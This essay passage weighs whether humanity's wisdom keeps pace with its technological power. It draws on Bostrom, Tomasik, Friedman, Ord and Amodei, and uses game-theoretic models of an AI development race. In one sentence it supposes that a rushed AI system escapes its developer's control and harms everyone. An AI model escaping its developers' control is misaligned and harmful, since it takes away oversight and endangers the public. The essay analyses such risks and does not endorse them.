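Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Only thirteen years later, in 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world around the middle of this century. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nine now have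 them.

These cases show that humanity can sometimes handle dangerous technology, but the details of the nuclear record are less reassuring. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a fellow officer, persuaded him not to. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Both men showed good judgement, but their government had built systems in which too much depended on the judgement of individual officers.

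Eighty-one years without nuclear war is also compatible with a serious risk. If the chance of war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for eighty-one years would be 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it would be only about 8 per cent. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the yearly risk has averaged less than 3 per cent, but it doesn't rule out 1 per cent, and at that rate a nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not.

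Survivorship is another reason for doubt. A civilization that destroys itself leaves nobody to study its record, so anyone who looks back will find that their civilization has survived so far, however reckless it was. This matters most for extinction. A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left historians to record it, so the absence of such a war is real evidence.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the Wikipedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far largely through luck rather than care or wisdom. Luck explains the nuclear case better than the other two, since eradicating smallpox took a deliberate campaign and the Montreal Protocol followed a scientific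 warning.

Incentives also favoured action against smallpox and ozone depletion. No government gained from keeping smallpox in circulation, and rich countries saved the cost of vaccinating their own people once it was gone. Some of the largest CFC manufacturers opposed limits at first, but they could expect to sell the substitutes. Because doing the right thing required little sacrifice, these successes may owe as much to incentives as to wisdom.

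### Incentives rather than ignorance

People can fully understand a danger and still gain by creating it. If people usually put technology to dangerous uses because they gain from it, better understanding will do little to prevent those uses.

Bostrom developed the idea of a vulnerable world partly around problems of this kind. The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (by Bostrom)* reproduces his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default ...". Nwogwugwu's *Notes* lists the three features of this condition as insufficient preventive policing, insufficient global governance and diverse motivations. The EA Forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities* defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall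 of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. People might recover from a disaster of that size, so Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if irreversible mistakes were rare.

One of his thought experiments supposes that anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million would use such a weapon to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers. If better moral education cut their number by 90%, 800 would remain. Raising average wisdom helps little when a few people can do so much damage.

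Another vulnerability is a process that makes money for whoever uses it but harms everyone. Imagine 1,000 companies, each of which can earn 1 by using the process while causing damage of 5, spread evenly over all of them. Each company suffers only 0.005 from its own use, so it gains 0.995 by going ahead. If they all go ahead, each earns 1 and suffers 5, for a net loss of 4. This can happen even if every manager does the calculation correctly.

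Bostrom's third kind of case is an arms race in which whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage. Understanding the other side clearly may make matters worse, because a government that realises how tempted its rival is to attack has more reason to attack first.

#### A race between two developers

A simple game shows what understanding can and can't do. Two developers, A and B, are each building a powerful AI system, and each must choose to be careful or to rush. The numbers show how well each developer does by its own standards, with A's result first.

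| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and neither developer has made a mistake. Both will rush even if each knows the whole table, knows that the other knows it, and regrets the outcome in advance.

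Now suppose researchers discover that a race would be catastrophic, so that both developers get −10 if both rush. The other numbers stay the same. Rushing is still better than being careful if the rival is careful (4 against 3), but it is now much worse if the rival rushes (−10 against 0). Each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. The game is now Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

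Knowing the danger has helped a great deal, because rushing is no longer a developer's best choice regardless of what its rival does. But the developers still disagree about which of them should hold back. If neither can predict the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each rushes with a probability of one in eleven. Both then rush only about 0.8 per cent of the time (one in 121). If they face a hundred separate decisions like this, however, the chance that they both rush at least once is about 56 per cent, which is far too high if a single disaster is irreversible.

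The discovery also helps only if both developers believe it. Suppose A understands the danger while B still thinks the original table is correct. B will rush, and A can predict this, so A will hold back and get 0 while B gets 4. B benefits from its ignorance, so a developer that understood the danger might gain by pretending not to.

In practice, people would learn only the probability of disaster. Suppose that if both developers rush, both get −10 with some probability and 1 otherwise. A developer that thinks the probability is 5 per cent expects 0.45 from rushing against a rival that rushes, which is better than the 0 it would get by being careful. One that thinks it is 20 per cent expects −1.2 and will hold back. The dividing line is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Better knowledge of the risk could therefore change what developers do, especially if their estimates are currently near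 that line.

#### Rivals who only want to win

Russell thought love of victory was a stronger motive than love of gain. He wrote that two football teams could score many more goals if they took turns kicking the ball into both nets, but nobody suggests it because each team wants to win. He thought big businesses and the nations behind them behaved the same way.

His point makes the developers' game worse. If each cares only about the difference between its own result and its rival's, two careful developers get 0 each, and so do two that rush into catastrophe. A lone rusher gets 4 and its rival gets −4. Rushing is therefore best whatever the other does, even when both know that a race would be catastrophic. A developer will still always rush if it dislikes its rival's gains only a little more than 70 per cent as much as it likes its own.

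But Russell also thought that people's long-run interests mostly coincide, and that they fail to see this because hatred and rivalry distort their judgement. He remembered reading about Quaker shopkeepers who charged fixed prices because they thought it dishonest to ask for more than they would accept. Bargaining had seemed to be in the shopkeepers' interest, but customers found fixed prices so convenient that the shopkeepers became rich. If Russell is right, the numbers in the first table often reflect people's mistaken beliefs about their interests, and wisdom would correct those beliefs.

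#### When a lone rusher also loses

The incentives objection holds only if a developer who rushes alone will do well. Suppose instead that a rushed AI system would escape its developer's control and harm everyone, so that each developer gets −10 if either rushes and 3 if both are careful. Neither can gain by rushing, whatever the other does, and once both understand this, the danger comes only from error or spite.

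Whether ignorance or incentives are to blame therefore depends on the technology, specifically on who would suffer from a disaster and how likely one is. Both are partly questions for research. Incentives are the larger problem with a weapon that its owner can aim at other people, but ignorance may matter more than the objection implies when developers may be unable to control the system they build.

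Amodei's account of the race, written in January 2026 when he headed one of the companies in it, is closer to the first table. He writes that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement between the two sides. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain, and notes that American policymakers have largely rejected even the simple measures his company proposed. His essay opens by asking whether humanity is mature enough, but he attributes the inability to stop mostly to money and power.

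### Whether coordination counts as wisdom

Supporters of the wisdom gap argument can reply that a wise civilization would change the payoffs. If the two developers agreed to a penalty of more than 1 for rushing, each would do better by being careful whatever the other did. With a penalty of 2, a developer facing a careful rival would get 2 by rushing and 3 by being careful, and one facing a rival who rushes would get −1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. The Montreal Protocol works partly this way, because its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Designing that rule took an understanding of institutions, which the argument has always counted as part of wisdom.

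The reply is fair, but it can make the argument trivial. If "wisdom" includes whatever would have prevented a disaster, every avoidable disaster shows a lack of wisdom by definition. The claim that outcomes depend on wisdom would then be true whatever happened, and would give no reason to fund philosophy rather than, say, police forces.

To avoid this, supporters have to define the understanding they want separately from its results. A government may lack a workable design for an agreement, or it may have a good design and refuse to sign. Only the first is a shortage of understanding. If negotiators had no way to check whether a rival was secretly training a powerful AI system, research into methods of checking might make an agreement possible, and the wisdom gap would be a useful diagnosis. But if reliable methods already existed and governments rejected them because they expected to win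 the race, more such research would change little.

There is evidence for both possibilities. Amodei complains that policymakers reject measures they already have, which suggests a lack of will. He also says no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists, and part of that problem may be technical. Anthropic mentions wisdom and coordination separately when it describes the civilization it would prefer. This usage is clearer, because a society can have either without the other.

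Bostrom's remedies show why coordination without judgement would be dangerous. He concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. A government with enough surveillance to stop every attacker could also use it to suppress all political opposition, which might lead to lock-in. People would need good moral and political judgement to decide whether to create such powers, what limits to put on them and whom to trust with them.

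A narrower version of the argument therefore survives the incentives objection. Understanding can reveal that a race is more dangerous than its participants believed, help people design agreements, and guide the use of any new powers of enforcement. It can't by itself make people keep an agreement they would gain by breaking. If this is right, research on treaties, verification and liability should take priority over a general effort to make people more thoughtful.

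### Whether AI widens the gap

AI will widen the gap between technological power and wisdom if it speeds up technical research more than it speeds up moral and institutional understanding. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. He says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which helps the company build the next generation of AI.

Governments took thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on a treaty. If technology advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy did not, thirteen years would bring as much technical change as 130 years do now. Faster software doesn't shorten the schedules of legislatures, courts and elections, so this concern is reasonable even if Amodei's forecast is several times too high.

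AI might also help people understand and govern what they build, so the forecast doesn't settle whether the gap between power and wisdom will widen. Amodei hopes people will use trustworthy AI systems to anticipate and prevent the problems that rapid progress causes. The gap will widen only if that help arrives more slowly, or is less reliable, than AI's help with engineering.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that closing the gap deserves priority. People must also be able to advance wisdom with reasonable effort, and the same effort must not achieve more if it goes into making technology safer or slowing down the most dangerous kinds.

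Russell also argued that people who lack kindness won't try to spread it. He imagined physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with a drug that made them benevolent. The physiologists would first have to take the drug themselves, he thought, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making soldiers more ferocious. People who lack wisdom may likewise not try to spread it. The problem is less severe if these qualities come in degrees, since a moderately sensible government could still pay for work that would make its successors more sensible.

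## Whether wisdom grows with time or with prosperity

Slowing technology would help close the wisdom gap only if people became wiser in the extra years. Someone who would rather see very powerful AI in 2060 than in 2040 is assuming that the people of 2060 would handle it better. But if people become wiser mainly because they become richer, delay alone may not help, and a long stagnation might make them less wise.

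### The case for more time

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were on the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he thinks they could not have matched the wisdom that people actually gained over the extra centuries. With worse political structures, worse social norms and less philosophical sophistication, they would have made worse decisions about AI.

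He also compares a society to a crystal, which has fewer defects if it grows slowly. In the same way, people who have longer to adapt to one level of technological power can improve conditions before they reach the next. He calls the analogy only suggestive.

Tomasik accepts that a richer world is more reflective, since growth encourages trade, democracy and concern for the long term. But he distinguishes how reflective a society is from how reflective it is at a given level of output or technology. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, the world will be equally rich at that point however fast it grew, so the benefits of wealth will be the same. Even if fast-growing societies gain more wisdom each year, they have fewer years before AI.

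But the medieval example doesn't separate the effects of time and prosperity. The centuries since the Middle Ages also brought printing, trade and mass education. If technology had stayed at its medieval level for another seven hundred years, people might have gained far less wisdom than they did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a more specific reason for wanting time in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He argued that AI safety research probably depends more on insights that build on one another, while many people can work in parallel on making AI powerful. A safety problem that takes ten discoveries, each needing two years and the result of the one before, would take twenty years no matter how many researchers a rich world could hire. Commenters replied that institutions such as peer review already help people divide up such work. One also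 pointed out that safety research was short of money, so growth might help it more than it helped a well-funded field like semiconductors.

### The case for growth

The best-known case that economic growth improves people morally is *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), a book by the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman. In *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), an article drawn from the book, Friedman argues that growth usually makes a society more tolerant, fair, socially mobile and democratic. He defines growth as a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens, so a boom that enriches only a few doesn't count.

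Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, explains why this might happen. People judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours, and satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other. When most people live better than they used to, they care less about staying ahead of immigrants, minorities or the poor. When incomes stagnate, they can feel better off only by getting ahead of someone else. Tomasik reports second-hand that the investor Peter Thiel similarly believes growth rewards cooperation, while stagnation makes people fight over fixed shares.

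Friedman's theory conflicts with Tomasik's, which attributes the social benefits of growth to how much a society produces. Friedman thinks the rate of growth matters in itself. He warns that a rich society can still become intolerant once enough people stop feeling that they are getting ahead. If he is right, a society that grows too slowly could be less tolerant at every level of technology.

Writers in the progress movement, who want faster scientific and economic advance, add that people learn to handle technology by having it. Clara Collier and Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, debate this in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*. Crawford gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which developed tests and standards for electrical parts, firefighting equipment and building materials in the late nineteenth and early twentieth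 centuries. He credits it with a dramatic fall in the number of fires. Its engineers could hardly have learned how wiring fails before it was in use. The physicist David Deutsch, who favors trial and error, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that most civilizations that perished could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, and very few by being more cautious about innovation.

This argument is strong for dangers like fire, because people can write a better building code after a city burns, but it is much weaker for mistakes no one can undo. Deutsch's examples of life-saving knowledge also include better political institutions, which Tomasik wants too.

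Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, questions whether rapid change makes people confident. She points out that electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly came between the 1880s and the 1930s, a time of great anxiety about technology. She thinks the optimism of the mid-twentieth century came more from stability than from rapid change, though she doesn't conclude that anyone should slow progress.

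### What the record shows

American attitudes to immigrants fit Friedman's theory fairly well. The anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s largely disappeared during the industrial expansion after the Civil War, and hostility returned in the agricultural depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress passed harsh immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924, after two economic downturns, and reformed the system in 1965, in the middle of a long boom. In Germany, the Nazi Party won only 2.8 per cent of the vote in 1928, before the Depression.

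The great exception is the United States in the 1930s, when the Depression made society more open and strengthened democracy. Friedman suggests that hardship was so severe and widespread that Americans felt they were all suffering together. But the Depression hit Germany even harder than other European countries and helped Hitler to power, so we can't use the explanation to predict which way a slump will push a country. Friedman also admits smaller exceptions, such as Bismarck's introduction of social insurance in the 1880s. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a review with the same title as the book, Wilkinson admires the range of Friedman's evidence but complains of partisanship and "theoretical fragility". For instance, Friedman counts the retreat from affirmative action as a symptom of stagnation, but people who oppose affirmative action on principle would not call the retreat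 a moral decline.

A review by Equitable Growth, an American research centre, cites figures that Friedman takes from the economist Alberto Alesina and others. In an average country in the late twentieth century, income per person fell by 1.4 per cent in the year of a military coup. It rose by 1.4 per cent in a year when power changed hands constitutionally, and by 2.7 per cent when it didn't change hands at all. The figures show that coups and bad years go together, but not which causes the other, since a coup can itself damage the economy. Friedman believes that causation runs both ways, because a society that bars women or minorities from jobs wastes much of its talent.

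He also forecast in 2005 that if China kept growing, its citizens would eventually enjoy more political democracy. In the two decades since, China has become far richer but is still a one-party state. This counts against his forecast, though he set no date, so it could still come true.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart collected better data by surveying people's values. He called people postmaterialist if they put freedom and self-expression above material security and order. In *Economic Security and Value Change*, Inglehart and Abramson (1994) found a trend towards postmaterialism over two decades in all eight West European countries with suitable data, even after allowing for inflation and unemployment. Postmaterialism also increased over about a decade in 18 of 20 societies on five continents. The values of young and old differed most in countries whose economies had grown rapidly,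 and hardly at all in those with little or no growth.

That pattern fits the idea that a secure childhood changes people's values for life, but doesn't prove it. Young people in growing economies have usually also had more schooling than their parents, and Inglehart acknowledged that this might explain part of the difference. Inglehart (2007) holds that the crucial factor is a sense of security about survival, and that income is only a convenient indicator of it. In *After Postmaterialism*, a reply to a critic, Inglehart adds that the shift depends on rising security. A government might therefore provide some of the same benefit through peace or social insurance, without faster technology.

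There is fairly good evidence that long stagnation makes people less tolerant, but tolerance is only part of wisdom. The abilities that matter most for handling dangerous technology are a government's abilities to foresee new dangers and to reach agreements with rivals. Neither Friedman's history nor Inglehart's surveys measure whether growth improves them.

### Two paths to the same technology

An example with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose AI arrives after technology has doubled twice, which takes 40 years on a slow path and 20 on a fast one. Suppose also that wisdom could be measured in points, though it has no real unit.

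| How people gain wisdom | Slow path, 40 years | Fast path, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year and 10 a doubling | 40 + 20 = 60 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| 10 points a doubling only | 20 | 20 |
| 1 point a year, plus 10 a doubling on the slow path or 25 on the fast | 40 + 20 = 60 | 20 + 50 = 70 |

Tomasik's view resembles the first row, and Friedman's could produce the third. The two paths tie if each doubling on the fast path yields 20 points, so in this example every doubling must yield twice as much wisdom under fast growth to make up for the lost years.

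Friedman's evidence doesn't show that it would. If living standards doubled along with technology, they would rise by about 3.5 per cent a year on the slow path and 7.2 per cent on the fast one. Most people on either path would live much better than their parents, but Friedman mainly compares growth with stagnation. His theory is a good reason to avoid a path with no growth, but a weak reason to prefer the faster growth over the slower growth here.

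Inglehart's theory even gives the slow path an advantage, because values change as one generation replaces another. He expected people who had spent their formative years in prosperity to start entering the electorate ten or fifteen years after it began. Suppose prosperity begins at the start of each path, the delay is fifteen years, and voters are spread evenly across a sixty-year age range. When AI arrives, these new voters will make up about 8 per cent of the electorate on the fast path and 42 per cent on the slow one. Rising prosperity also makes older people somewhat more postmaterialist straight away, so the two electorates' values would differ less than these percentages do.

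To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to compare countries at the same level of income or technology, not in the same year. South Korea went from extreme poverty to a fairly high income in roughly 25 years, and democracy followed somewhat later. If fast growers like South Korea usually had better institutions at a given income than countries that took a century to reach it, that would support the third row. But a country that develops late can copy laws and ideas that others spent generations working out, while the world as a whole has nobody to copy when a new technology arrives.

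A more direct test would be to measure the delay between a technology and the rules that make it safe. If fast-growing countries took as many years to adapt as slow-growing ones, wisdom would seem to depend on time. If countries growing twice as fast adapted in half the time, it would seem to depend on how much prosperity had grown. Historians could also look for improvements in law and moral thought during long periods when living standards barely rose. Many such improvements would favour time over prosperity as the explanation.

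The example assumes that AI and the rest of the economy advance together, and Tomasik gives reasons to doubt this. A new cold war could slow growth while governments poured money into military research, so a poorer world might get AI sooner and in worse circumstances. A government short of money might agree to disarm, or it might cut research on risks first. Growth in poor countries might spread democracy or add competitors to an arms race. Tomasik finds the overall effect of growth unclear. Even if growth did make the world wiser, he doubts that promoting it in general would be the best use of anyone's effort, because it already has powerful supporters.

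### Bringing everything forward

In the second row, people are equally wise when AI arrives on either path, and the fast path may look better because they enjoy the benefits of technology sooner. Toby Ord found a gap in this reasoning. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines all progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, happening a year earlier. He measures the value of the future by adding up the quality of life over time, as he does in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

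Suppose humanity has five years left, with quality of life at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 60. If an asteroid will end everything on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year changes these to 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, for a total of 65. But if humanity will destroy itself with an invention it makes at the end of the fifth year, advancing progress also brings that invention a year earlier. People then get only 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 50, because they have skipped the first year and gained nothing in its place. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album whose songs keep getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

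Ord argues that the historical benefits of progress alone can't settle whether to speed it up, because that also depends on what will eventually end humanity. He doesn't claim that progress is bad or that stasis would be better. Like Christiano, he thinks natural risks are small compared with those that progress seems to create. If advancing everything turned out to be harmful, he thinks the remedy might be to advance moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delay technological progress.

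His calculation leaves open whether faster growth would make people wise enough to avoid the fatal invention. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model a related possibility, that people spend more on safety as they become richer. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a forum discussion, offers their work as an answer to Ord. If that effect is strong enough, faster growth could get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. But in another discussion, *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader of such a model noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. People who worry about AI mostly worry about the next 20 to 100 years, so if growth improved safety only after that, it would be too late to address their concern.

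## Whether greater understanding benefits everyone

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik claims that a more reflective world would be positive-sum, leaving every party better off by its own values. People who want to settle the stars and people who, like him, mainly want less suffering would both have better prospects. If he is right, people can work together to make humanity wiser without first agreeing about ethics. The claim holds best for understanding that helps rivals reach agreements. It fails in several other cases, some of which Tomasik himself identifies.

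### From arms race to compromise

Tomasik's argument starts with a race to build powerful AI. Each team is under pressure to produce something that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team would build with more time, and no team can risk considering what the others want. If people can restrain the race, the teams will have time to negotiate, and each can expect to get more from a deal than from the race.

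*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of such a deal. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the animals' suffering. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if this means eliminating most habitats. If they fight, each side has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the future. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and the result might still be worth 60 to the ecologists. Both sides would then get 60 for certain.

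Two sides can reach a settlement without caring about each other's values, but the terms depend on their power and may be unfair. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to a war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. Ecologists with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse a 60 per cent share and insist on more than 80 per cent.

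Better understanding helps when rivals misjudge their chances. If each side wrongly thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 70 from fighting and turns down the deal. Once both learn that their chances are even, both should accept it.

More knowledge can also prevent a deal. If both sides discover that the ecologists are sure to win, the ecologists have no reason to accept less than 100, and the welfarists get nothing. Before the discovery, each side was equally likely to win, so finding out lowers each side's expected payoff from 60 to 50. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an unveiling hazard. For example, rich people might stop supporting a social safety net if they were certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would need it. Rivals should therefore try to reach a binding agreement before they learn who will win.

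Some parties would refuse any such agreement. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square of the resources they control would rather fight for everything at even odds than accept half. Half the resources would give them only a quarter of the maximum satisfaction, while an even chance of getting everything is worth half the maximum on average. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle. Offering people money to give up a holy place seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may trade one sacred value for another.

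### Whether reflection brings values together

Compromise would be easier if people's values became more alike as they reflected. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would. People's values could move further apart, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With much more advanced technology, someone who wanted lives of pure bliss and someone who wanted people to get what they prefer might try to create very different kinds of life.

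People with different values could still trade, and sometimes a larger difference makes this easier. Two groups that want to use the same resources to worship different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

Threats are a more serious problem, because a better understanding of other people's values makes it easier to extort things from them as well as to trade with them. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can offer to treat animals well in exchange for something she wants, or she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays. A fair trade leaves both of them better off, but if she makes the threat, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if she had never been there, whether or not he pays.

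### Gains in resources and losses in results

Even without threats, greater wisdom can give everyone more means to pursue their goals and still leave some people worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay illustrates this with two Stone Age tribes. One thinks the Earth is beautiful in its natural state, and the other wants to develop it. While neither knows how to change much, the first tribe gets its way by default. If both become wiser, the second tribe might succeed in developing the Earth, which would leave the first worse off even if it had gained more wisdom than the second.

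Tomasik considers his example somewhat misleading, because wisdom also helps people avoid war. Without it, the tribe that wants development might attack and win, whereas wiser tribes could agree to develop modestly and protect nature. This defence of wisdom works if the tribes will gain the ability to develop the land anyway, since the tribe that opposes development will then need an agreement, but not if they would gain that ability only by becoming wiser.

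Tomasik's other example concerns shelters that would help civilization recover after a catastrophe, which he probably opposes because survivors might spread suffering into space. Suppose ten people work for shelters and one works against them, and that progress depends on the difference, which is 9. If education multiplies both groups by 100, the difference becomes 1,000 − 100 = 900. The opponents are then much worse off if what matters is the amount of work people do, though an election would turn out the same because each side's share of the votes wouldn't change. To bring the difference back to about 9, education would also have to persuade roughly 445 of the 1,000 supporters to change sides.

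Opponents of space colonisation might do better by bargaining with its supporters. Tomasik is willing to let others pursue colonisation and hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against suffering. His side is small in this example, so it could not demand much, but the supporters might agree to safeguards that barely interfere with their plans.

Two parties' goals can be so opposed that nobody should want both to be better informed. If the American government and a terrorist group settled a disagreement about how to make a dirty bomb, both would have more accurate beliefs, but the government would probably be worse off. Better decision tools could also strengthen harmful institutions.

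Some people don't want to change their minds. Tomasik imagines a farmer called Joe who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to persuade him otherwise. By Joe's present values, even a sound argument that changed his mind would harm him. Tomasik accepts this, and suggests that Joe might agree to listen in exchange for a couple of shirts, since Joe's side has little chance of winning anyway. Few people would regret Joe's loss, but anyone who wants to persuade him regardless is relying on a judgement about which values are better, and therefore on someone's view of what counts as wise. They can't also claim that the change benefits everyone by each person's own values.

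### When only the careful slow down

The benefits of reflection also depend on who does it. If only careful people slow down to think, they lose influence over what gets built, a problem Tomasik calls "selective reflectiveness".

Suppose two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. The careful one would handle it safely 90 per cent of the time and the careless one 50 per cent, so the chance of a safe outcome is 70 per cent. The careful developer then stops to think until it is sure to handle the system safely, which cuts its chance of finishing first to 20 per cent. The chance of a safe outcome falls to 60 per cent, because the careless developer will probably build the system first. The delay would have been worthwhile only if the careful developer had kept more than a 40 per cent chance of finishing first.

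But suppose the careful developer publishes what it learned, and its rival can then handle the system safely 75 per cent of the time. The chance of a safe outcome becomes 80 per cent, even though the careful developer still usually loses.

The proposal therefore fails if only some people reflect carefully, doing so makes them lose their lead, their rivals learn nothing from it, and whoever finishes first decides the outcome for everyone. These conditions won't always all hold at once. For instance, a company can hire philosophers without taking engineers off their work, and research on making AI safe is often useful to competitors. In such cases, uneven reflection affects only who should slow down first and what they should share.

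The leader is usually in the best position to slow down first. Bostrom argues that a country with much stronger conventional forces than its enemies might be unwise to rush to invent a fission bomb. Its secrets would leak, its enemies would catch up, and any future war would be more destructive. It might do better to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead. A country that is level with its rivals would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so it needs an agreement first.

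In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. He thought Chinese control of the future could be slightly worse, because China's government was more authoritarian and it cared less about animal welfare. But he guessed that this mattered very little compared with the speed of the whole world's progress. Most civilian technology crosses borders, and he thought the United States tended to set the pace in military technology, so slower American work would probably reduce the pressure on other countries. He last revised the essay in 2015, and this argument becomes weaker as the American lead shrinks.

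Selective reflectiveness can also fail without a race. In what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse, one party acting alone can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose ten laboratories each decide independently whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. Making one laboratory infallible reduces this only to 61 per cent, while halving the error rate at all ten reduces it to 40 per cent.

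### Political ideas that led to disaster

Spreading ideas more widely does not always help, because some ideas have led to terrible harm. Marxism began as a serious attempt to understand history and economics. Governments that claimed to follow it later applied it to whole countries while silencing the people who could have told them it was failing.

From 1929, Stalin's government forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms, which helped cause a famine that killed at least five million people in 1932 and 1933. When the 1937 census counted millions fewer people than the government expected, the government suppressed the results and had several of the statisticians shot. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and abolished money after taking power in 1975. In less than four years, between one and a half and two million of the country's about eight million people died. Several of the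 movement's leaders had studied in Paris, yet Bostrom notes that the regime marked the entire intellectual class for extermination. In both countries, a political theory took hold before there were courts, newspapers or elections strong enough to check it.

A supporter of Tomasik's proposal can reply that these disasters came from too little wisdom, not too much thought. Wise rulers would have tried collective farming in a few places first and would have wanted an honest census. Rejecting all new political ideas would also be dangerous. Bostrom points out that ideology helped the American civil rights movement push back racial discrimination. He adds that demanding abolition instead of better conditions for slaves is a radical idea in a society that practises slavery.

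The reply is reasonable, but nothing could refute it if supporting a disaster is enough to make someone count as unwise. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Someone could say he had great philosophical ability but no wisdom, and say the same of any philosopher who did something similar.

Supporters of the reply would have to specify in advance which habits count as wise to make it testable. These might include trying policies on a small scale, publishing the results and protecting critics. If governments with these habits adopted ruinous ideas as often as other governments, the reply would be wrong. The Soviet and Cambodian cases fit the testable version, but they are weak evidence for it because people remember them for how badly they ended. They also count against the simpler hope that educated people interested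 in big ideas will govern more safely. Tomasik's programme of liberal-arts education and public discussion therefore needs to include ways to detect when an idea is failing.

### True ideas that do harm

Spreading true information can also cause harm or enable someone to cause it, a risk Bostrom calls an information hazard. The obvious examples are technical, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, but several of his categories of hazard apply to strategy and philosophy.

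A general idea can be enough to help an attacker, as the idea of a nuclear fission bomb was. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also be harmful. If researchers publish a careful list of a country's greatest weaknesses so that it can defend itself, they also show its enemies where to look. Trying to suppress the list may make this worse, since people tend to assume that secrets are valuable.

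Knowledge can also weaken the person who has it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who puts on a blindfold can't see when to swerve, so the other driver has to give way, though they would crash if both wore blindfolds. Bostrom calls the risk of losing this sort of advantage a commitment hazard. It counts against the view that greater understanding always helps people pursue their own goals.

Philosophical ideas can do harm by undermining good habits. People are often honest because they expect others to be honest, so an accurate report that corruption is common could make it more common. Bostrom also warns that people who learn about biases and critical philosophy may simply become better at explaining away objections. They may, for example, find a fallacy in every argument they dislike.

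Some of these dangers come from knowing only part of the truth. In another of Bostrom's examples, Bob believes that everything in a certain scripture is true and that he must obey it. Telling him, correctly, that the scripture commands people to drink sea water could harm him. He would be safer if he also learned why the command is mistaken. But more information won't always help, and Bostrom leaves open whether more knowledge is generally safer.

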